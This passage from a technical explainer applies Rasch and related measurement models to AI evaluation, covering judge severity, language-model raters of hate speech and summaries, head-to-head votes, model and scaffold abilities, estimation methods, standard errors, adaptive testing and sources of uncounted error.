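If the lenient judge marks only the weaker answer and the severe judge only the better one, the weaker answer gets the higher long-run average mark, 2.20 against 1.50. To correct for this, the analyst converts each average to a location in logits and adds the judge's severity. Both judges' marks then place the better answer at 1.0 and the weaker one at 0.5. A single mark is a whole number and locates an answer only roughly.

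To make the correction, the analyst must know the judges' severities, so the judges must have marked some of the same answers or be linked through other judges. With pass/fail marks, if two judges differ in severity by two logits, then among the answers that only one of them passes, the lenient judge should pass exp(2), or about 7.39, times as many as the severe judge, however good the answers are. If each judge marks a different system and nothing links them, the analyst cannot tell a lenient judge from a strong system, because adding one logit to both the system's ability and its judge's severity leaves every predicted mark unchanged.

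### Language models as judges of hate speech

*Rating the Raters*, by Pratik Sachdeva and Nathan Boudol, applies the many-facet model to language models that rate text written by people. Here θ is the hatefulness of a social media comment, and the items are ten survey questions about it. The mildest questions ask about negative sentiment and disrespect, and the most extreme ask whether the comment calls for violence or genocide. A judge with high severity is less likely than others to describe a comment as hateful. The questions come from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for which 11,143 people rated 50,070 comments.

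Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, the same questions about up to 5,990 comments. They also had 33 models rate 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings.

They first built a scale from the nine models' ratings alone. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but spaced some of the questions differently. The questions about respect, insult and attack were similarly spaced on both scales, while those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. Greater consistency in the models' answers can't alone explain this difference, because it would stretch the whole logit scale, not just the upper end.

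The answer categories also worked badly at the upper end. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated thresholds for each question separately, as in the partial credit model. The thresholds were in order for questions such as sentiment and respect, but in no consistent order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models nevertheless agreed fairly well about violence, scoring 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. High agreement among judges therefore does not guarantee that their rating scale works. Human raters had similar trouble with the genocide question, so the creators of the corpus merged that question's five answers into two.

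Sachdeva and Boudol then fixed the comments and questions at their human-scale locations and estimated each model's severity. All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they described comments as hateful more readily. GPT-5.4 was at −0.18 and GPT-OSS 120B at −0.76. GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings were therefore 2.1 times those of a judge at zero. Across the 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 (p = 0.0015) with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. More capable models tended to describe comments as hateful less readily, but many of the 33 come from the same few developers, so they are not independent data points.

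A single severity for each model did not explain all the differences. When Sachdeva and Boudol allowed severity to vary by question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models applied the label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but most identified dehumanisation, violence or genocide less readily. For example, about 88% of both humans and models rated one comment about disabled people as violent, but 75% of humans and 11% of models rated it as genocidal. Adding a constant to all of a model's ratings can't correct differences that vary by question. Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted, and all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the basic equation predicted.

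Putting the genocide question first and the sentiment question last also made most models more severe, but the change was significant only for the four models with the lowest capability scores: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. It was largest for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing the higher rating fell by a factor of 1.84, or 0.61 logits. That is most of the distance between this model and a judge at zero severity, so a severity estimate applies to a model and its prompt together. Asking the questions one at a time changed most severities only slightly, but MiniMax M2.5 went from −0.40 to −1.03.

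These results come from one mostly English corpus, and each model rated each comment only once per condition. They give good reason to check language-model judges question by question, but they do not establish how well the many-facet model fits tests of ability.

### Language models as judges of summaries

After a severity correction, two groups of judges can agree on average but still disagree about individual cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues looked for such disagreements in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), using SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had marked 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues had 17 openly available language models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, mark the same summaries.

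Cong and colleagues fitted a many-facet model to each group of judges separately, with the four criteria as the items. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37, partly because of which judges were in each group. When they kept only the experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose to 0.69.

Cong and colleagues next calculated what they call residual hardness. For each summary and criterion, it is the average distance between the judges' marks and the marks the fitted model predicted. A high value means that the judges disagreed or that the fitted model missed something about the case. Hardness for humans and hardness for language models had a rank correlation of 0.09, and the correlation was also low for the experts and the larger models. When they fitted one model to all the judges together, the correlation was 0.10.

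The mismatch depended on the criterion. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its residual was above the median for that group of judges:

| Criterion | Hard for humans | Hard for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

They suggest that consistency is hard for language models because it requires checking facts against the article. The large gaps for consistency and coherence are more informative than the correlation of 0.09. An average over eight human marks, or only three in the expert group, is noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Noise affects the quality estimates less because they combine the marks on all four criteria.

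Residual hardness also means something different for the two groups. Each language model ran in a deterministic mode that always gives the same mark, so its residuals reflect fixed differences between its marks and those the equation predicts, not variation between runs. Cong and colleagues also forced the thresholds into ascending order, so their analysis could not have detected the kind of disorder that Sachdeva and Boudol found.

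Cong and colleagues' results could still help decide which cases need a human judge. They used features such as the length of the article and the number of digits in the summary to predict which cases would be easy for humans but hard for language models. The predictions were better than chance but far from reliable. Given one such case and one other case, the method ranked the pair correctly 63% of the time.

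### Head-to-head votes

Another way to deal with severity is to have the judge compare two answers directly. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model for such comparisons in 1952:

P(system 1 beats system 2) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ₁ − θ₂))).

The Bradley–Terry model is the Rasch equation with the rival system's ability in place of the item's difficulty. It follows from the Rasch model when a judge marks two systems' answers to the same question separately and passes exactly one. The odds that the passing answer is system 1's are exp(θ₁ − θ₂), just as they are for items that only one of two systems solves. The judge's severity and the question's difficulty both cancel out.

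Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to rank chatbots. Visitors to the website ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site reports the results in Elo-style points, and about 174 points equal one logit.

We can test additivity against the votes. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is one logit, so A should beat C 88% of the time. If C wins most of its contests with A, no additive scale can describe the three systems. This could happen if voters reward accuracy in some pairings and a friendly style in others. A judge's preference for the first answer is easier to handle, because we can add a constant to the logit for whichever system goes first.

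Votes also provide less information than marks in one respect. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* points out that a comparison can rank A above B but cannot show that both are bad. Bradley–Terry abilities are relative to the other systems, so if every system improved by one logit, the expected votes would not change.

### Separating a language model from its scaffold

One can also split the ability term itself. For coding agents, Ge and colleagues give the language model and the scaffold around it separate abilities:

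logit of success = θ(model) + θ(scaffold) − β.

This equation keeps the Rasch restriction that every task has the same discrimination, so a better scaffold multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. The factor is also the same for every language model, because the equation has no term for particular pairings of model and scaffold.

Ge and colleagues fitted this model to four coding benchmarks, with 72 scaffolds in all. Few agents appear on more than one of these leaderboards, but many language models and scaffolds do, and these link the benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 has an ability of 3.33, while the scaffolds Claude Code and ForgeCode have abilities of −0.71 and 0.77. The average task in GSO, a benchmark on making programs faster, has a difficulty of 2.91. The equation predicts that Claude Opus 4.6 would solve such a task 43% of the time with Claude Code and 77% of the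 time with ForgeCode. The prediction relies heavily on additivity, since Claude Code's results all come from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The zero for scaffolds is arbitrary, as on any Rasch scale, so only the differences between scaffolds are meaningful.

To test the decomposition, Ge and colleagues predicted the results of agents whose language model and scaffold each appeared in the data, but never together. They measured accuracy as the chance that a successful attempt has a higher predicted probability of success than a failed one. On SWE-bench Verified, this was 0.930, compared with 0.852 for predictions from each task's average success rate alone and 0.949 for a Rasch model fitted to data that included the results being predicted.

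These predictions are strong, but they don't establish that the two abilities combine by addition. In a related test on SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues replaced the sum with either the larger or the smaller of the two abilities. Both alternatives scored 0.937, while the sum scored 0.939. The accuracy measure depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so it provides little evidence about the spacing of the scale.

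The scaffold estimates are also much less reliable than those for language models. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 occur only once, so the data can't show whether they are good in general or just suit the language model they ran with. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the language-model abilities estimated from the full data correlated at 0.974 with those estimated only from runs that used a single scaffold, Terminus 2. But those runs were part of the full data, and the average language model appeared with only three scaffolds. Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may fail as developers increasingly train language models together with their own scaffolds. A scaffold could then raise one language model's success rate and lower another's, so a single ability would no longer describe it.

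## How are a system's location and its standard error estimated?

Analysts usually estimate abilities and difficulties in two stages from a response matrix, which records each system's successes and failures on the items. In calibration, they estimate item difficulties from many systems' answers. In scoring, they hold those difficulties fixed and estimate one system's ability from its own answers. Scoring also yields a standard error, which is the typical amount the estimate would vary if a system of the same ability answered the same items again.

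### The likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers under a particular choice of abilities and difficulties. In the Rasch model, answers are independent given those values, so the likelihood is a product with one factor per cell of the matrix, p for a success and 1 − p for a failure.

Suppose a system solves an item of difficulty β = 0 and fails one of difficulty β = 2. If its ability is θ = 0, the probability of this result is 0.50 × 0.88, or 0.44. If its ability is θ = 1, the probability is 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53. The result is most probable at θ = 1, so that is the maximum likelihood estimate.

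### Estimating the difficulties

Joint maximum likelihood estimates all the abilities and difficulties at once. At the solution, each system's expected number of successes equals its actual number, and the same holds for each item. The method is simple and fast, but it exaggerates distances. In the earlier example, system 1 solves 73 of the 100 items that only one of the two systems solves, so the gap is ln(73/27), or about one logit. The joint method also estimates the difficulty of each of these items, and the likelihood is highest when they lie halfway between the two systems. Each system is then only half the gap from the items, so the estimated gap has to be about two logits to give system 1 a 73% chance of solving them.

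More items don't help, because each adds another unknown difficulty. With N systems, the joint method stretches the distances between them by a factor of roughly N/(N − 1), which adds 10% for 11 systems and 0.6% for 172. This preserves the ranking but overstates how many logits separate two systems. Textbooks usually describe the reverse case, in which many people take a short test and the item difficulties spread out too far. *Item Response Theory* (2021) cites a 1977 proof by Shelby Haberman that the estimates of ability and difficulty both become accurate if the numbers of test-takers and items grow together at a suitable rate. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) extends the result to matrices in which most cells are empty, provided the gaps occur at random. Gaps in AI data are often not random, since old systems tend not to have been tested on the newest items.

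Conditional maximum likelihood removes the bias by using the sufficiency of the total score. Given that a system solved r items, the probability that it solved one particular set of r items is

exp(−sum of β over that set) / (sum of the same expression over all sets of r items).

Ability has cancelled out, so the analyst can estimate the difficulties without estimating any abilities. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) uses this method throughout. The analyst can also condition on how many systems solved each item, which removes the difficulties and leaves the abilities. The formula ln(73/27) is the simplest case of this second version, which suits AI benchmarks because they typically have far more items than systems. Both versions require all items to have the same discrimination.

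Marginal maximum likelihood assumes a distribution of abilities, usually a normal one, and averages the probability of each system's answers over that distribution. Software typically alternates between working out which abilities are plausible for each system under the current difficulties and improving the difficulties. This method also works for the two-parameter model. However, AI systems are not a random sample from a normal population, because many are variants of one another and analysts choose which to include. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) started with more than 3,000 language models and dropped the very weakest, partly to bring the distribution closer to normal.

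Few evaluators have thousands of systems. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted two-parameter models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that ordinary maximum likelihood was usually unstable. They split the language models in half and fitted each half separately. On AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding prior distributions that penalise extreme values raised this to 68%. The Rasch model avoids this particular problem because it does not estimate discrimination.

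The joint method is still used despite its bias. Linacre (2007), in *Warm's Mean Weighted Likelihood Estimates (WLE) of Rasch Measures*, explains why the Rasch programs Winsteps and Facets do not use marginal estimation. Both are designed to treat rows and columns alike, so that exchanging test-takers and items changes the results as little as possible. Marginal estimation breaks this symmetry because it assumes a distribution for the abilities but not for the difficulties.

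### Scoring one system on five items

Once the difficulties are available, only θ remains unknown. The slope of the log-likelihood is the system's actual score minus its expected score, so the maximum likelihood estimate is the ability at which the two are equal. No formula gives this ability directly when the items differ in difficulty, but repeated correction finds it quickly:

new θ = old θ + (actual score − expected score) / (sum of p(1 − p)).

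The sum in the denominator is the rate at which the expected score rises with ability. Suppose a system solves four of five items, whose difficulties are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Starting from θ = 0, its chances of success are 0.88, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12, which add up to an expected score of 2.5. The actual score is 1.5 higher, so the estimate has to rise:

| Step | θ | Expected score | Sum of p(1 − p) | Correction |
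|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 2.500 | 0.853 | +1.758 |
| 2 | 1.758 | 3.891 | 0.667 | +0.163 |
| 3 | 1.921 | 3.997 | 0.632 | +0.004 |

The estimate settles at 1.93. It would be the same whichever item the system had failed.

### The standard error depends on location

The sum of p(1 − p) is called the information, written I, and it also determines the standard error. A single answer, scored 0 or 1, has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent answers add up, so the total score has variance I and standard deviation √I. One extra point of score moves the ability estimate by about 1/I. The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore about √I/I, which gives

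standard error = 1/√I.

In the five-item example, I is 0.63 and the standard error is 1.26 logits. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.5 to 4.4 logits, so five items give a very imprecise estimate.

An item provides the most information, 0.25, when the system has an even chance of solving it. One hundred such items give I = 25 and a standard error of 0.20. If the same 100 items lie three logits below the system, it solves each with probability 0.953. Each item then contributes only 0.045, I falls to 4.5, and the standard error rises to 0.47:

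| System's distance above 100 equal items (logits) | Expected score | Information | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 19.7 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 10.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 1.23 |

A benchmark that the leading systems have nearly saturated measures those systems least precisely. Matching the precision of 100 items at a system's level would take about 550 items three logits below it.

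Error bars on percentages make a leading system appear to be measured more precisely, because a percentage has little room to vary near its ceiling. On 100 items, the standard error of percent correct is 5 points for a system expected to solve half of them, but only 2.1 points for one expected to solve 95.3%. In logits, however, going from 50 to 51 correct answers moves the estimate by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 moves it by 0.70. An error in the answer key for one item can therefore shift a leading system's estimate by more than half a logit.

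The formula treats the item difficulties as exact. Zhang and Lu (2007) warn in *Refinement of a Bias-Correction Procedure for the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* that this can be misleading. The formula also does not account for the choice of items or for how well the Rasch model fits the data.

### Warm's correction and Bayesian estimates

Maximum likelihood estimates of ability lie slightly too far from the centre of the test. In 1983, Frederic Lord derived the approximate size of this bias, −J/(2I²), where J is the sum of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) over the items. Warm (1989), in *Weighted likelihood estimation of ability in item response theory*, introduced a method that removes it. His estimate is the ability at which

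actual score − expected score + J/(2I) = 0.

The extra term pulls the estimate towards the centre. In the five-item example, it lowers the estimate from 1.93 to 1.70.

The correction matters less on longer tests. Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, checked it on 25 items spaced 0.2 logits apart, using all 33,554,432 possible patterns of answers. The bias was below 0.1 logits for abilities within two logits of the centre, and the largest correction was 0.23 logits, at an ability of 3.6. The standard error was much larger than the bias, at about 0.5 logits over most of the range.

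A Bayesian estimate combines the answers with a prior distribution, which expresses what abilities the analyst expected beforehand. The analyst reports either the peak or the mean of the combined distribution. With a standard normal prior, the peak for the five-item example is at 0.82, less than half the maximum likelihood estimate, because the prior contributes one unit of information and the five answers contribute less.

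With 100 items matched to the system's ability, the answers provide 25 units of information, and the prior pulls the estimate only about 4% of the way towards the prior's centre. With 100 items that are three logits too easy, the answers provide 4.5 units and the pull is roughly 18%. A prior centred on the average system therefore makes the top systems on a saturated benchmark look closer to the rest than they would from their answers alone. Priors are still useful early in a test, when maximum likelihood and Warm's method can be erratic. Li and colleagues used Bayesian means during a test and Warm's method for the full set of items.

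### Perfect and zero scores

If a system solves every item, a higher ability always makes the result more probable, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. A score of zero sends it to minus infinity. The usual remedies give finite numbers, but they can disagree widely:

| Method | 4 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct | 100 of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.93 | Infinite | Infinite |
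| Maximum likelihood, with 0.3 points taken off a perfect score | 1.93 | 3.51 | 5.81 |
| Warm's estimate | 1.70 | 3.32 | 5.30 |
| Bayesian peak, standard normal prior | 0.82 | 1.38 | 3.36 |

The first two columns use the five items above, and the last assumes 100 items at β = 0. Linacre used the 0.3-point adjustment in his test of Warm's method. For the 100-item test, the finite estimates differ by up to 2.4 logits, and the answers give no basis for choosing among them.

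For a perfect score, a lower bound is more informative. A system with a 97% chance of solving each of 100 equally difficult items would solve all of them about 5% of the time. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the system is at least 3.5 logits above the items, but finding an upper limit requires harder items.

Items have the same problem when every system solves them or none does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items before fitting their models. *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020) describes another remedy, restricting all estimates to a limited range. Items that no current system can solve are still worth keeping, because they may be the only ones that can measure the next generation of systems.

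*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) had 20 such items. It tested 11 AI agents on finding and repairing security flaws in 250 software repositories, with four attempts at each, and every agent failed every attempt on these 20. A Rasch analysis placed 66 tasks above the ability of the strongest agent. The paper estimated the uncertainty in this count by bootstrap, resampling the data and refitting the model 300 times, which gave a 95% interval of 48 to 78 tasks.

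### Is one system better than another?

If two estimates have independent errors, the standard error of their difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Suppose two systems are at 1.0 and 1.5 logits, each with a standard error of 0.20 from 100 matched items. They differ by 0.5 logits, and the standard error of the difference is 0.28. The difference is 1.77 times its standard error, below the 1.96 required at the usual 95% level, and its 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 1.05. With about 123 matched items per system, the same difference would just reach the threshold.

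Checking whether two error bars overlap is a stricter test than testing the difference between the systems directly. With standard errors of 0.20, the two 95% intervals overlap until the systems are 0.78 logits apart, although a difference of 0.55 is significant. In the CWE-bench analysis, the intervals of the four leading agents overlap. The overlap alone does not prove that the agents are indistinguishable, but their success rates are also within three percentage points of one another. Comparing many systems creates the opposite risk of finding differences by chance. Eleven agents form 55 pairs, and if all were equally able, two or three pairs would still be expected to pass the 95% threshold.

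If the Rasch model holds and the item difficulties are known exactly, the errors in two systems' estimates are independent, even if both systems answered the same items. But two versions of one system may share blind spots that make both estimates too low on the same set of items. The shared error cancels in the difference, so the formula overstates the uncertainty. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example would be 0.20 instead of 0.28, and the difference of 0.5 logits would be significant.

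### Separation and reliability

Reliability summarises how well a test distinguishes the systems in a particular group. It is the share of the variation in estimated abilities that is not due to error:

R = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the estimated abilities).

Separation expresses the same comparison as the ratio of the abilities' standard deviation, after removing the error variance, to the typical standard error. It equals √(R/(1 − R)), so a reliability R of 0.95 corresponds to a separation of about 4.4.

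Reliability and separation both depend on which systems are in the group. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1 logit and each has a standard error of 0.20, reliability is 0.96 and separation is 4.9. Among a few leading systems whose estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.3 logits, the same standard errors give a reliability of 0.56 and a separation of 1.1. Adding old, weak systems to a leaderboard therefore raises its reliability without making the order of the top systems more certain.

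### Choosing items to suit the system

Items near a system's ability provide the most information, so adaptive testing selects items during the test. It starts with a rough estimate of ability, gives the system the unused item with the largest p(1 − p), updates the estimate and repeats. Under the Rasch model, this item is always the one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate. The test ends after a fixed number of items or once the standard error falls below a target. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies both stopping rules to medical questions.

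Suppose 100 items are spread evenly from −4 to 4 logits. A system at θ = 3 that is given all of them has a standard error of 0.33, and 37 items at its own level would give the same precision. An adaptive test needs a few more than 37, because it chooses its first items using poor estimates of θ. It also needs a bank with enough items near the system's level. If every item is too easy, the test can only choose the hardest ones available.

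*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared adaptive and random selection of questions, using Rasch difficulties estimated from the answers of 172 language models. Adaptive selection reached a reliability of 0.95 with 53% fewer questions on average, and up to 86% fewer. The average saving is plausible, since it implies that a random question provided slightly less than half the maximum information. But the test-takers were simulated, with abilities drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the experiment does not show how real systems would behave.

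Their reported reliability of 0.95 after 31 questions on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Even if all 31 questions matched a test-taker's ability perfectly, the information would be 7.75 and the standard error 0.36 logits. If abilities have a standard deviation of one logit, the reliability would then be at most about 0.89, and reaching 0.95 would take at least 76 questions.

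Tests on real systems have found both smaller and larger savings. *SecProbe* (2026) measures the ability of coding agents to avoid or repair security flaws. For agents not used in the calibration, adaptive selection needed 140 tasks to reduce the typical error to 0.15, compared with 181 for random selection and 194 for a fixed order. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover the full score on several safety benchmarks. Both studies used a two-parameter model, in which an item's information is a²p(1 − p), so an item with twice the discrimination (a) gives four times as much information at the same p.

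Standard errors from different measurement models are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues used a three-parameter model, which weights items by discrimination and has a different unit from the Rasch logit. They stopped their tests at a standard error of 0.1, which took an average of 70 items on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. A Rasch test would need at least 400 items to reach a standard error of 0.1 logits.

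Their results also suggest that the stated standard error can be too small. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 have an average size of 0.08. The adaptive estimates differed from the full-benchmark estimates by an average of 0.155 on WinoGrande and 0.157 on HellaSwag, which tests how well a system can continue everyday scenarios. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, the average difference was 0.064. Some of the discrepancy may come from the use of Bayesian means for the short tests and Warm's method for the full ones.

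An evaluator who only wants a ranking can stop even sooner. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) extended a Rasch-type model to continuous scores, such as measures of translation quality, in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*. Their method tests neighbouring systems in the ranking whose order is still uncertain, and stops when every neighbouring pair differs significantly or the budget runs out. It used 2% of the items, and 99% of the orderings it marked as confident were correct. The 2% excludes calibration, which requires other systems to answer every item first. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the savings outweigh the calibration effort after about 70 evaluations on the same dataset.

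An adaptive test also makes percent correct useless for comparing systems, because each system gets items that it solves about half the time. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of repeated tests on one commercial AI agent, therefore uses the agent's estimated ability to predict its chance of solving each item it did not attempt. The study then combines these predictions with the observed answers to estimate the pass rate on the complete benchmark.

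## What does the stated standard error leave out?

The formula 1/√I assumes that the item difficulties are known exactly, the answers are independent and the Rasch model is true. But other calibrating systems would have produced different difficulties, other questions might have suited the system better, and another prompt might have changed its success rate. Each of these adds error that the formula leaves out. If the sources of error are independent, their variances add, so a standard error of 0.20 logits from the formula and a further error of 0.15 logits give a total of 0.25 logits.

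### New runs or new questions?

An evaluator can repeat a test with the same questions or with new ones. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's February 2026 summary of the study by Keller and colleagues, defines a kind of accuracy for each case. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected success rate on the fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its expected success rate on the wider population of questions that the benchmark is supposed to represent. An estimate of generalized accuracy has a wider interval because it also depends on which questions are in the benchmark.

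Suppose a system solves half of a benchmark's 100 items 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its accuracy is 60%, and a single answer has a variance of 0.24. Of this, 0.15 comes from run-to-run variation (the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7) and 0.09 from differences between items. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Runs per item | Same 100 items | 100 new items |
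|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.0 |

The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, is 4.9 points for one run per item. NIST explains that this is valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy over the population of items behind the benchmark, but too large for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of items. More runs can eliminate the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, but only more items can bring the standard error for generalized accuracy below 3.0 points. Two systems can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly over the population behind it.

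The evaluator has to run items more than once to separate the two parts without a further statistical model. If a system succeeds in a fraction q of K runs on an item, q(1 − q)K/(K − 1) estimates the run-to-run variance on that item. A few runs may be enough if the estimate for each task also draws on data from the other tasks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a distribution of success rates across tasks, and its estimates from five runs per task closely follow a reference based on 80 runs.

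The split also shows whether extra runs or extra questions would reduce the error more. The systems that NIST tested averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Repeated runs on the same question gave more consistent results for "Penguins in a Table" than for "Formal Fallacies", but results varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore help more on "Formal Fallacies", and extra questions would help more on "Penguins in a Table".

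A Rasch analysis accounts for the known difficulties of items, but not for a system finding particular items unexpectedly easy or hard. Suppose that all 100 items in the example were equally difficult for the calibrating systems, so that the Rasch model predicts a 60% chance of a correct answer on each. With five runs per item, the information formula treats the results as 500 independent answers and gives a standard error of 0.09 logits. The actual standard error is 0.07 logits for new runs of the same items and 0.14 logits for new items.

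### How mixed models relate to the Rasch model

NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which combine fixed effects, estimated as separate constants, with random effects, treated as draws from a distribution. A simple version for an AI benchmark is

logit of success = θ − β, with β drawn from a normal distribution.

This is the Rasch equation with the added assumption that the item difficulties are a random sample from a population. Each system's ability is still fixed. Marginal maximum likelihood usually treats the abilities as random and the difficulties as fixed instead. Treating difficulties as random suits an evaluator who wants to compare particular systems and generalise beyond the questions used.

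Generalized accuracy is then the average chance of success over the distribution of item difficulties. If difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 logits, a system at θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item of average difficulty, but its average chance over the population of items is about 65%.

NIST fitted mixed models to the results of 22 language models on BIG-Bench Hard, the multilingual test Global-MMLU Lite, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on assumptions about the distribution of difficulties and about how systems and items combine. The analyst can check some of these assumptions, but no calculation can make a hand-picked benchmark a random sample. For example, GPQA-Diamond's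 chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than its physics and biology questions, so a population of questions with a different share of chemistry would have a different generalized accuracy.

The independence assumption can matter just as much. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers using a mixed model, with a fixed effect for each reviewer and a random effect for each paper. For the difference in factual correctness between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human reviewer, the p-value was .046 when the analysis averaged over each paper and below .001 in the mixed model. The mixed model treats a reviewer's comments on one paper as independent once the paper's effect is known. If one misunderstanding led to several wrong comments, the smaller p-value would overstate the evidence.

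### Error in the item difficulties

Item difficulties are also estimates. Under the Rasch model, errors in the difficulties shift a system's ability estimate by approximately the weighted average of those errors. Each item's weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the system's probability of answering it correctly. Independent errors in many items therefore largely cancel.

Rasch practitioners have long regarded the error from calibration as negligible. Wright (1993), in *Anchoring & Standard-Errors*, cites Robert Mislevy's finding that calibrating on only 50 people raises the error variance by about 5%, and therefore the standard error by 2.5%, provided the test suits the people taking it. The added variance is inversely proportional to the number of test-takers used for calibration, so with 12 AI systems it would be about 21%, and the standard error would rise by 10%.

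The problem can be worse at the ends of the scale. Cheng and Yuan (2010), in *The Impact of Fallible Item Parameter Estimates on Latent Trait Recovery*, simulated a 40-item mathematics test under a two-parameter model. They calibrated the items on 200 simulated people and then scored 200 others at each of nine abilities. Their correction adds a term for the uncertainty in the item estimates:

| True ability | Actual spread of estimates | Information formula | Corrected standard error |
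|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

At an ability of 2, a 95% interval calculated from the information formula would contain the true ability only about 81% of the time, assuming the errors are normal and unbiased. The hardest item had a difficulty of 0.8, so people at this ability were well above every item on the test, as a leading AI system is on a saturated benchmark.

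But calibration error is probably not the main cause of this gap. When Cheng and Yuan calibrated on 2,000 people instead of 200, the actual spread at an ability of 2 was still 0.86. Perfect scores probably contributed, since the simulation gave them an ability estimate of 4.0. Fixing that would take harder items rather than a larger calibration sample.

Adaptive tests can also appear more precise than they are, because they use estimated item parameters to choose items. In a two-parameter model, they favour items whose discrimination is overestimated. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* (Fink, König and Frey, 2025) compares three ways of including the uncertainty in the item parameters, two of which treat the parameters as variables measured with error.

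A general remedy, called multiple imputation, is to draw many sets of item difficulties from their estimated joint distribution and score the system with each set. The total error variance is the average squared standard error plus the variance of the ability estimates across sets. *Improving reliability estimation in cognitive diagnosis modeling* applies this method to a related family of test models.

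### Related tasks

A system often succeeds or fails on several tasks from one code repository together. To allow for this, the analyst can divide the items into groups and calculate

standard error² = sum over groups of (actual score − expected score)² / I².

If all the answers are independent and the Rasch model holds, this is about 1/I on average when there are many groups. If answers within a group are positively correlated, the groups deviate further from their expected scores and the standard error rises. For example, a test might have 500 equally difficult tasks, 50 from each of ten repositories, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same repository. The true error variance is then 5.9 times as large as it would be if the answers were independent, and the true standard error is 2.4 times as large. The 500 tasks give about as much precision as 85 independent ones.

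The calculation is unreliable when there are few groups. At the maximum likelihood estimate, the actual and expected total scores are equal, so a single group would give a standard error of zero. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that standard errors are also too small for benchmarks concentrated on two to ten sources, whether the analyst uses this kind of formula or resamples whole groups. Small-sample corrections help, but they still use only the sources in the benchmark.

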